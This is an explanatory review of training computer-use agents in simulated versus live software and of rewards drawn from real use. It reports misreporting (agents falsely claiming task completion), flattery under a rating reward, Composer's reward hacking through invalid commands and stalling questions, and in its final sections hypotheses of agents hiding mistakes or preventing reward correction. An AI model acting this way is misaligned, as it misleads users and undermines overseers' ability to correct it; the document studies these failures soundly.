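*GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared the speed of live and simulated practice on tasks from WeChat mini-apps, small applications that run inside Tencent's messaging app. A language model rebuilt each task as a small web application, using a recorded attempt on the real app. One action took 4.81 seconds on the live apps and 0.42 seconds on the rebuilt ones. A whole attempt took about 14 minutes on the live apps and 6 on the rebuilt ones, a proportionally smaller difference because the agent's own computation takes time in both.

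Cao and colleagues estimate that 12,000 live attempts would cost about $28,000, nearly all of it for renting phones in the cloud. Rebuilding 1,118 tasks cost $302. They put the running cost of the rebuilt apps at zero, which ignores the machines the apps run on, but those machines would have to be very expensive for the rebuilt apps to cost more than live attempts.

Agents can still be trained on live websites. OpenWebRL, a web agent with 4 billion parameters, was trained with reinforcement learning on 2,102 tasks across 704 live websites, and its WebVoyager score rose from 60.2% to 74.1%. These figures appear in *WebHarbor* (2026), which introduces a suite of 153 replica websites. The paper also reports that bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web's live tasks, and that changes to websites had made 22% of WebVoyager's tasks outdated.

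Agents can practice on public websites, at some expense and with interruptions. The case for simulation is much stronger for tasks behind a login, such as handling a meeting request, where the main problem is the harm an agent could do while it learns.

#### Better rewards, but a small effect

In the rebuilt mini-apps, a program can score attempts by reading the application's state. This program gave full marks to 49.0% of the trained agent's attempts at the test tasks, while a model judge accepted 71.8%. The judge was probably far too lenient, which supports the premise that simulation allows more accurate scoring.

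The effect on training was tiny, however. Agents trained in the rebuilt apps succeeded on 41.61% of the 149 live test tasks when the judge supplied the rewards and 42.28% when the program did, a difference of one task. A program can also score the simulated task accurately but fail to check something that matters in the live one, as the duplicate notices show.

### Does the skill carry over?

The most important premise is that skills learned in simulation transfer to live software. Awadallah and colleagues tested this for Fara-1.5 by building replicas of four websites from the WebVoyager benchmark. They collected demonstrations on the replicas, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate them, and tested it on the live sites. They trained the control model on only a small number of demonstrations from unrelated sites, enough for it to operate the test software.

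| Live site | Control | With replica demonstrations | Full Fara-1.5 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% | 96.7% |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% | 85.4% |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% | 87.4% |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% | 88.6% |
| Combined | 73.4% | 83.4% | 89.8% |

The model improved on all four sites, although the replicas lacked the live sites' advertisements, delays and changing content. The percentages fit a total of about 150 tasks, so the ten-point gain is roughly 15 tasks. But the control had no data from these sites and less practice overall, so some of the gain may come from the extra practice. A control trained on the same number of demonstrations from replicas of other sites would have separated the effect of extra practice from the effect of practice on these sites. The results were scored by WebVoyager's own judge, which marks many failed attempts as successes.

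The test also used imitation learning, and transfer might be worse after reinforcement learning, which can teach an agent to exploit simulator errors. Cao and colleagues tested transfer after reinforcement learning with a 32-billion-parameter agent, whose work on the live mini-apps was judged by people. The agent completed 55 of 149 tasks (36.91%) before reinforcement learning, 61 (40.94%) after training on live apps and 63 (42.28%) after training on rebuilt ones. Simulated training did about as well as live training, but a lead of two tasks doesn't show that it is better.

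*WebHarbor* reports a larger comparison on websites. Its developers started from the OpenWebRL model as it was before live training. They used the same training method and the same kind of reward, GPT-4.1's judgment of the agent's final answer. They trained on 2,288 tasks across 123 replicas. The replicas included none of the 15 WebVoyager sites, so the agent had to handle websites that were both live and new to it.

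| Reinforcement learning | WebVoyager (live) | Online-Mind2Web (live) | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 47.0% | 26.1% |
| On live websites | 74.1% | 67.0% | 20.4% |
| On replicas | 81.2% | 70.4% | 28.8% |

This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning in simulation can carry over to live websites. The gains over the starting model, 21.0 and 23.4 points, are too large to dismiss easily. The lead over live training is less certain because the live-benchmark scores for the other two models come from OpenWebRL's paper, and the websites may have changed between the tests. The live results also exclude invalid attempts, such as those blocked by a CAPTCHA, and the developers trained only one model.

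Training on live websites can also transfer poorly. After such training, OpenWebRL did worse on WebArena than the model it started from. In a version of WebArena where agents had to log in themselves with credentials from the instruction, the replica-trained agent's score fell by 2.7 points to 26.1%, and OpenWebRL's fell by 3.6 points to 16.8%. The replica-trained agent's smaller drop may be due to the many replica training tasks that involve logging in, but the difference between the drops is only about two of 226 tasks.

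Requests like the meeting example remain mostly untested on live websites. Of the 139 Online-Mind2Web tasks on which all three agents had a valid attempt, 128 involved only finding information. The replica-trained agent's advantage on transactions and other lasting changes was measured on WebArena and the replicas, where actions have no real-world effect. The mini-app tasks are closer to such requests, since they include services such as shopping and food delivery, but there are only 149 of them and the data is private.

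#### From the open web to simulated applications

Awadallah and colleagues also report a test of transfer from the open web to simulation. Fara-7B, which was trained only on the open web, averaged 18.8% on their six simulated applications, with 16.4% in the mail application and 11.6% in the calendar. Fara-1.5's 9-billion-parameter model, which was trained in those applications, averaged 71.8%.

They take this as evidence that experience of public pages doesn't prepare an agent for applications behind a login. That is plausible, but Fara-7B's developers had also trained it never to cross a critical point, such as sending an email, so it can't complete many tasks in a mail application however well it understands the screen. The two models also differ in size and in the rest of their training. We therefore can't tell from the low score how much the change of environment lowered performance.

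#### From one simulation to another

Wang and colleagues tested their CUA-Gym agents on WebArena, whose sites don't appear in the training set. The smaller model gained 3.7 points, from 40.8% to 44.5%, and the larger gained 2.0, from 54.0% to 56.0%. Their gains on OSWorld-Verified were larger, at 7.6 and 10.4 points.

The gains are smaller, as one would expect on a benchmark that resembles the training tasks less closely. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that their verified websites helped most on outside benchmarks with a similar structure. But WebArena is also a set of simulated websites, run on the tester's own machines, so the result shows that skills carry over from one simulation to another. Live software could still differ from both simulations in the same way, for instance by being slower.

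Simulated scores also predict live scores poorly. In the *WebHarbor* tests, four agents scored 4.4 to 18.8 points higher on replicas of the WebVoyager sites than on the live sites. The agents ranked in the same order on both, so a developer might use replicas to choose between agents, but four agents are too small a sample to rely on. *WebHarbor* attributes the higher scores to the absence of blocked pages and outdated content, but scores would also rise if the replicas were easier to use than the live sites.

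### Disturbances that simulations leave out

Wang and colleagues say their rebuilt websites don't reproduce login procedures, connections to other services, network delays, limits on requests or rare server failures. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such things can matter. It gave eight models 149 tasks on ten simulated websites, then disturbed the same sites in six ways. The table gives the average share of checkpoints that the models passed.

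| Condition | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|
| Undisturbed | about 54% |
| Clutter and decoys in the page code | 49.8% |
| Actions sometimes fail | 46.1% |
| Elements moved, rotated or resized | 45.8% |
| Pop-ups interrupt the task | 43.0% |
| Some buttons need a double-click, and the page explains this | 31.3% |
| Some buttons need a double-click, without explanation | 26.2% |

Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint in every condition. They averaged 7 steps on the undisturbed sites and at most 10.3 on the disturbed ones, so the tasks were still easy for a person.

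Changes in how the sites responded to clicks lowered performance the most, which suggests that developers should copy a program's behaviour at least as carefully as its appearance. But the ranking depends partly on how severe Bai and colleagues made each disturbance. For example, actions failed 35% of the time, and real websites seldom require a double-click where a single click is normal. Pop-ups are common, though, and they alone lowered performance by about 11 points.

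The models also became worse at recognising failure. In the worst case, they claimed to have completed 5.3 times as many tasks as they had. An agent whose click on "Send" has no effect might therefore tell the user that everyone knows about the new time. The models, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from around 2025, so newer ones may cope better.

### Narrowing the gap

Robotics offers three remedies, and the evidence for them in computer use is uneven.

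#### Varying the simulation

With domain randomization, developers vary the simulator's settings during training so that a robot can't depend on any one version. Liu and David distinguish visual randomization, which changes features such as lighting and textures, from dynamics randomization, which changes physical properties. In one of their examples, OpenAI trained a robotic hand in simulation while varying the size, mass and friction of objects, and the learned skill worked on the physical hand.

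For a simulated calendar, the visual version would vary colours, layouts and button positions. The dynamics version would add slow responses, failed clicks and pop-ups, and vary the calendar's rules. Half the training calendars could notify attendees automatically and display "Guests notified", while the rest would leave notification to the agent. If the reward penalised duplicate notifications, the agent could learn to look for the notice before writing an email. If the calendar didn't show whether it had notified attendees, the agent couldn't tell from the screen whether to email them.

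There is little direct evidence that training on simulated delays and failures makes computer-use agents more robust on live software. *StressWeb* shows that agents need this robustness but doesn't train them on the disturbed sites. The nearest result comes from Echoverse, where practice with many date pickers helped the agent use unseen ones. That result covers variety in a single control and doesn't involve delays or failures.

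Randomization may also be harder for software than for robots. An engineer can choose a sensible range for a surface's friction without knowing the exact value, but a developer who doesn't know that the live calendar sends notices won't think to vary that feature. Liu and David similarly point out that artificially added noise rarely captures the full complexity of real conditions.

#### Mixing in live data

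Roboticists also use real data to adapt what a model learned in simulation, a method called domain adaptation. The simplest equivalent for computer use is to include recordings from live software in the training set. In Fara-1.5's training data, 60.0% of the examples come from web trajectories and 12.8% from simulated applications.

The fully trained model scored 89.8% on the four sites in the replica test, and the model with replica demonstrations scored 83.4%. This fits the idea that live data helps, but the full training set is also larger and includes other material, such as exercises in locating buttons. To isolate the effect of live data, Awadallah and colleagues would have needed to replace some replica demonstrations with live ones while keeping the total the same.

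The premise that a little live data can correct the rest therefore has the weakest support of the four. *WebHarbor* used no live data in its reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much is necessary. Live data is also of limited use for the meeting request, because recordings from public websites contain no private calendars. They can teach an agent to handle advertisements and slow pages, but not automatic notices.

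#### Correcting the simulator

Developers can also change the simulator when it behaves differently from the real system. Roboticists have used robots' real experience to adapt simulators since at least 2019, in work that Liu and David cite. The closest work in computer use is by Cao and colleagues, who build simulated apps from recorded attempts on the real ones. They keep failed attempts because these still show how the app looks and how one page leads to another.

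People can also catch differences by comparing a replica with the live site. In a pilot study of 26 *WebHarbor* replicas, 13 had visual defects and 14 had broken or shallow interactions. The coding agents that built the replicas had often overlooked these problems. Reviewers then compared each replica with its original in two or three rounds, each lasting one to two hours.

Neither team uses a trained agent's failures on live software to correct the simulator before training again. Li and colleagues say that how to evaluate fidelity is under-researched, so there isn't yet a standard way to decide which differences between the simulator and live software deserve attention.

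For calendars, a developer could begin with a few test accounts on the live service, so that no one's colleagues are involved. After each action, a program would perform the same action in the simulated calendar and compare the screens, events and inboxes. If 300 independently sampled steps showed no meaningful difference, the developer could be about 95% confident that the average rate of such differences was below 1%. Confirming a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 steps. The simulator's lack of automatic notices would probably show up much sooner, when the agent first moved a meeting and a test inbox received a message that the simulated calendar had not sent.

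## Rewards taken from real use

Test accounts on a live calendar can show whether a simulation copies the software correctly, but nobody is waiting for the meetings in them. A downstream reward is a measure of what the user finally wanted from a task, observed in real use. For the meeting request, a developer could take measurements at several points:

| What the developer measures | When the result arrives | What else affects it |
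|---|---|---|
| The calendar and messages are right | Seconds after the attempt | Very little |
| The user accepts the result | Minutes or days later, if the user looks at all | How carefully the user checks |
| People come on Friday | Friday at 10:00 | Illness, other meetings, late trains |
| The project gains from the meeting | Weeks later, if ever | Budgets, staff, other people's decisions |

Each measure in the table reflects the user's reason for making the request more closely than the one above it. A correct calendar entry for a Friday meeting doesn't help if half the attendees never work on Fridays. But measures lower in the table give later and fewer results, since a project may involve hundreds of requests to an agent and has only one final outcome.

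Other causes also weaken the signal, as a verifier's random errors do. Suppose everyone comes on Friday after 90% of successful attempts and after 30% of failed ones, because colleagues sometimes pass on the news. If the agent's success rate rises by ten points, the rate of full attendance rises by six. If the project meets its deadline 61% of the time after successful attempts and 60% after failed ones, the same improvement raises the rate of deadlines met by a tenth of a point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 45% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 390 attempts per version of the agent when measuring success directly, about 1,000 when measuring attendance, and about 3.7 million when measuring deadlines met.

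The later measures depend on the user's decision as well as the agent's work. An agent rewarded for attendance might learn to schedule the meeting for Monday, when more people are free, even though the user asked for Friday.

### Signals that users leave behind

Explicit ratings measure how the user felt at the moment of rating. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used such ratings to train a chat assistant. Users gave a heart to only about 0.1% of its messages, so the team trained a second model to predict whether a response would get one. They used that prediction as a reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with randomly assigned users, hearts rose by 9.7% when the prediction had a weight of 0.1 and by 28% when it had a weight of 0.3.

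The assistant's tone became noticeably more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell further as the weight increased. Its safety score also fell. When training pushed too hard for hearts, the assistant began ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" A computer-use agent could similarly tell users that everyone is looking forward to Friday, regardless of what the emails in their inboxes say. A user might discover this only after their rating has been added to the data.

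Han and colleagues used the predictor to evaluate the assistant as well as to train it. Across ten earlier versions, the predictor's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts after release, so the team could use it to spot a version that users would like less before releasing it. They caution that very long-term signals, such as whether a user keeps coming back, can be much harder to model.

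Acceptance is a more common signal than a rating, because users have to do something with the agent's work anyway. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on it directly. Its Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses a key to accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If users accept with probability p, a suggestion earns on average

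0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from making a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Rewarding the acceptance rate alone would have favoured a model that makes only obvious suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement is that programmers saw fewer bad suggestions.

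For an agent that acts by itself, the equivalent signal is whether the user leaves its work in place. If the agent moves a meeting from Thursday to Friday and the user moves it back, the user is clearly unhappy with something, but a user who leaves it on Friday may not have looked. The agent could therefore earn more reward by making its mistakes harder to notice. The signal is also weakest for some of the worst errors, because users can't undo actions such as sending an email.

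Repeated requests reveal failures that the user noticed and thought worth reporting. They can also contain a correction, such as "You forgot to tell Anna." *OpenClaw-RL* uses both. A judge model reads the user's next message and scores the agent's previous action +1, 0 or −1. If the message contains a useful correction, the judge turns it into a short hint. The system then adds the hint to the input of the agent's own model, measures how this changes the probability of each word in its response, and trains the model towards the changed probabilities. However, an agent can also reduce complaints by giving false reassurance, or by being so unhelpful that users finish the job by hand and say nothing.

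A human takeover, in which the user takes control partway through a task, comes closer to showing where the agent went wrong. But people also take over to type a password or because they have changed their minds. An agent could avoid takeovers by rushing through steps where users tend to interrupt, or by working in a window they can't see.

Business results, such as meeting attendance or hours saved, are the hardest signals for an agent to inflate by sending the user a cheerful message. The agent can still raise them in unwelcome ways, for instance by marking a meeting as compulsory and sending five reminders. Attendance at least depends on people other than the user. Ratings, complaints and takeovers all come from the user, so they would not reflect the attendees' annoyance at the reminders.

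### What people prefer when they compare agents

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected people's judgements of agents on tasks those people had set. A participant chooses Windows or Ubuntu, sets up the desktop and writes an instruction. Two anonymous agents carry it out on identical virtual machines. The participant watches both recordings side by side, picks the better agent or declares a tie, and says whether each did the task correctly.

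After filtering, the study had 2,201 votes from 1,058 people, most of them paid. The ranking comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a rating E such that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first with a score of 1167, and OpenAI's Operator scored 1064. That gap corresponds to an expected win rate of about 64% for Sonnet 4 in contests between the two. All 12 agents date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking will probably become outdated sooner than the findings about what people value.

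Participants' votes depended most on whether the agent had done the task correctly. When both agents had, neither the number of steps nor the time per step consistently affected the vote. This is some reason not to weight efficiency heavily in a reward, though a participant comparing two recordings may be more patient than a user waiting to get the computer back.

Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. In a smaller study of 100 selected cases, people sometimes preferred an agent that failed if it had understood the request, made real progress or tried to correct its mistakes. Bowen Wang and colleagues conclude from these cases that completeness at each turn shapes preferences more than the final state does. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their finding about correctness, which is based on far more votes. More likely, the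 way an agent works decides close contests.

The effect of questions could also be due to skill at the tasks, since Claude Sonnet 4 was good at both asking questions and doing the tasks. Operator, which also used questions well, is a more telling example. People judged only 37.4% of its attempts correct, compared with 49.9% for ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5, yet its rating was just 28 points lower, which corresponds to losing 54% of contests.

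The agents ranked differently in the arena than on static benchmarks. Among agents with scores on both WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, Operator and UI-TARS-1.5 took the top two places on each, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat them both in the arena. The paper is inconsistent about whether Operator or UI-TARS-1.5 came next. CoAct-1, an agent that can also write code, had a reported score of 60.1% on OSWorld-Verified, but people judged 41.8% of its arena attempts correct. It often wrote code for ordinary tasks that needed only a few clicks, and the resulting errors didn't show on the screen.

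Human preferences explain only part of these reversals. When the researchers divided 1,000 of the arena's tasks into those that resembled OSWorld's and those that didn't, the agents ranked differently in the two groups, and UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the tasks that resembled OSWorld's. The arena's instructions averaged about 17 words and were often ambiguous, so an agent trained on precise instructions was at a disadvantage no matter who judged it.

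The votes are not yet a downstream reward, because participants judged what they saw on a virtual machine and no real colleagues were waiting to hear about a meeting. The study also did not train an agent on the votes. An agent trained on them might learn to ask one polite question every time, whether or not it needed the answer.

### Training on live feedback

Group-relative training compares several attempts at the same request, so it doesn't fit live use, where the agent would have to move the same real meeting eight times, for example. A developer can instead compare each attempt's reward with the average for other requests, or train a model on real users' reactions, as Meta did, and use it to score any number of practice attempts.

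The published case closest to a computer-use agent is Cursor's Composer, which edits code and runs commands for a programmer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer, so they take rewards from real programmers. In each cycle, they collect billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model, turn the users' responses into rewards and update the model. The new version must pass a set of tests before release. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the feedback still comes from the version being trained.

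In live comparisons, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company reports no uncertainty estimates for these figures and has an interest in showing improvement, but gains this small are plausible. Because the reward is noisy, each update needs a large batch of sessions.

Composer also found two ways to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding sessions in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting those commands as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it never wrote. The team saw in monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. A computer-use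 agent with the same incentive could keep asking the user questions, such as which project meeting they meant, instead of acting.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is riskier in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when their work isn't done. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. Both exploits arose because the rewards didn't capture what users wanted. Programmers usually find out when an edit is missing, but someone using a computer-use agent may never find out that it emailed the wrong person.

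Live feedback hasn't replaced simulation at Cursor either. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2.

No developer seems to have published an equivalent for computer use. Companies may be doing it privately, but the published systems that come closest all lack the real user:

- *OpenClaw-RL* has the machinery to learn from people's replies, but language models played the users in its experiments. The agent needed about 10 sessions to learn the preferences of a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher together, and 15 when it learned each separately. In the separate case, simply storing notes about the user worked equally fast. The preferences were also simple, such as avoiding bold text. Its agent for graphical interfaces trained on OSWorld tasks.
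- *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) trains on live iPhone apps running on virtual devices. Gemini 3.5 Flash supplies the user's answers and a model judge supplies the reward.
- *ClawGUI* extends training from emulators to physical phones, which its developers describe as almost unexplored. This makes the device real, but the reward still doesn't come from a user.

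### The case for learning from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make the general argument that rewards should come from measured consequences, such as exam results for a language tutor. They object to human prejudgement, in which a person scores an action without seeing what happens next. An agent trained this way can't discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate, which limits how good it can become. A person's report can also serve as a reward if it describes a consequence, such as how a cake tasted rather than how good the recipe looked.

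By this standard, a judge that scores a draft email against a rubric is prejudging it, while attendance on Friday is a consequence of sending it. An agent trained on attendance might learn that more people come when the subject line includes the new time, even if no rubric mentions subject lines.

A single measured signal would make a poor goal for a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that the user can steer. A neural network reads the agent's dealings with the user and the environment, and combines the relevant signals into one number. The user's satisfaction then corrects the network. If φ stands for the network's settings, the two levels are

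lower level: the agent learns the policy π_φ that maximises the expected reward r_φ
upper level: the system adjusts φ to maximise the user's satisfaction with π_φ

A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning from other signals. For example, if the agent began sending five reminders to raise attendance, the user's complaints would lead the system to penalize the agent for sending reminders.

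Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that an agent can raise any measured signal without helping the user. An agent rewarded for its user's daily steps could attach the fitness tracker to a paint shaker. He accepts that developers can correct this today by changing the reward and retraining, but expects that to fail once an agent plans well enough to anticipate the correction and prevent it. Silver and Sutton think trial and error can often correct misaligned rewards. They admit that this isn't guaranteed and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents run autonomously for long periods.

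Byrnes's prediction is about agents much more capable than Composer, whose developers found and fixed its exploits. A weaker form of his objection already applies, because training can discourage a harmful action only after the agent has tried it on users. If an agent handles 100,000 requests a day, tries something harmful in one of every thousand, and is updated every five hours, it would harm about 20 users before the first update could discourage the behavior. Reinforcement learning depends on trying different actions, so a developer can't eliminate this risk without limiting what the agent learns.

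Delay makes the problem worse. If a user makes the meeting request at 10:00 on Wednesday, attendance becomes known 48 hours later, and by then a model on Cursor's schedule would have been updated nine times. Silver and Sutton concede that real consequences take time, but they see this as a benefit because it naturally limits how fast AI could improve itself.

Consent and privacy are harder to handle for computer use than for a code editor. A recording of the meeting task shows the user's inbox and calendar, including messages from people who have never heard of the agent. Everyone who took part in Computer Agent Arena gave informed consent, and the researchers filtered personal content out of the data they released. A developer could also ask the user for consent, but it would be impractical to ask every attendee and the outside client, who would also be part of the experiment.

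Silver and Sutton are probably right that prejudgement limits what an agent can discover, but that is seldom the main difficulty with a request like this one. People know what a correctly moved meeting looks like, and most of the failures described so far came from checks that left out something the people who wrote them would have recognised as important. Learning from consequences helps more with open-ended work, such as planning the project itself, where nobody can write down the right answer in advance.

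### Releasing an agent in stages

A developer can limit the harm by giving the agent more freedom step by step, and each stage yields different information for the reward:

| Stage | What happens with the meeting request | What the developer can use as a reward | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing only | The user moves the meeting while the agent predicts each action | Whether the predictions match | Whether a different action would have worked too |
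| Proposing actions | The agent suggests a new time and a draft email, and the user carries them out | Whether the user accepts, edits or rejects them | Mistakes that the user overlooks |
| Acting with approval | The agent moves the meeting and asks at critical points | Approvals and refusals, then undoing and complaints | Whether the user read the question before agreeing |
| Acting alone | The agent does everything and reports back | Undoing, complaints, attendance | Failures that nobody notices or reports |

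An agent that only observes can make mistakes without hurting anyone, but its reward penalises it for choosing a better route than the user did. Cursor's Tab belongs to the second stage, where users accept or reject the agent's suggestions. A bad suggestion from Tab distracts the user only for a moment, so it is reasonable to show suggestions with more than a 25% chance of being accepted. With a reward of 1 − c for acceptance and −c for rejection, this threshold is c, and a developer whose agent drafts emails to clients could set c much higher.

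Composer works mostly without asking the programmer for input, and the programmer reviews the result. Composer currently gets feedback within about an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to make feedback less frequent but clearer, since the user will be judging a finished piece of work.

User approval can be an unreliable reward signal because users who have agreed to thirty harmless requests may agree to the next one without reading it. Training would then reward whatever that request contained. With users' prior agreement, a developer could occasionally show them a proposal containing a deliberate mistake, and block it if they approve, to estimate how often users approve faulty proposals.

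The safest stages also provide the kind of reward that Silver and Sutton criticise, because a user who accepts a draft email is judging it before anyone has received it. The consequences become visible only when the agent's work reaches other people, which is also when it can do harm. A developer can ease this conflict by removing the approval step for one type of action at a time. The agent might change private reminders without asking, because the user can reverse that with one click, but still ask before sending any email. It would then learn from the consequences of actions that are easy to undo and from approvals for the rest.
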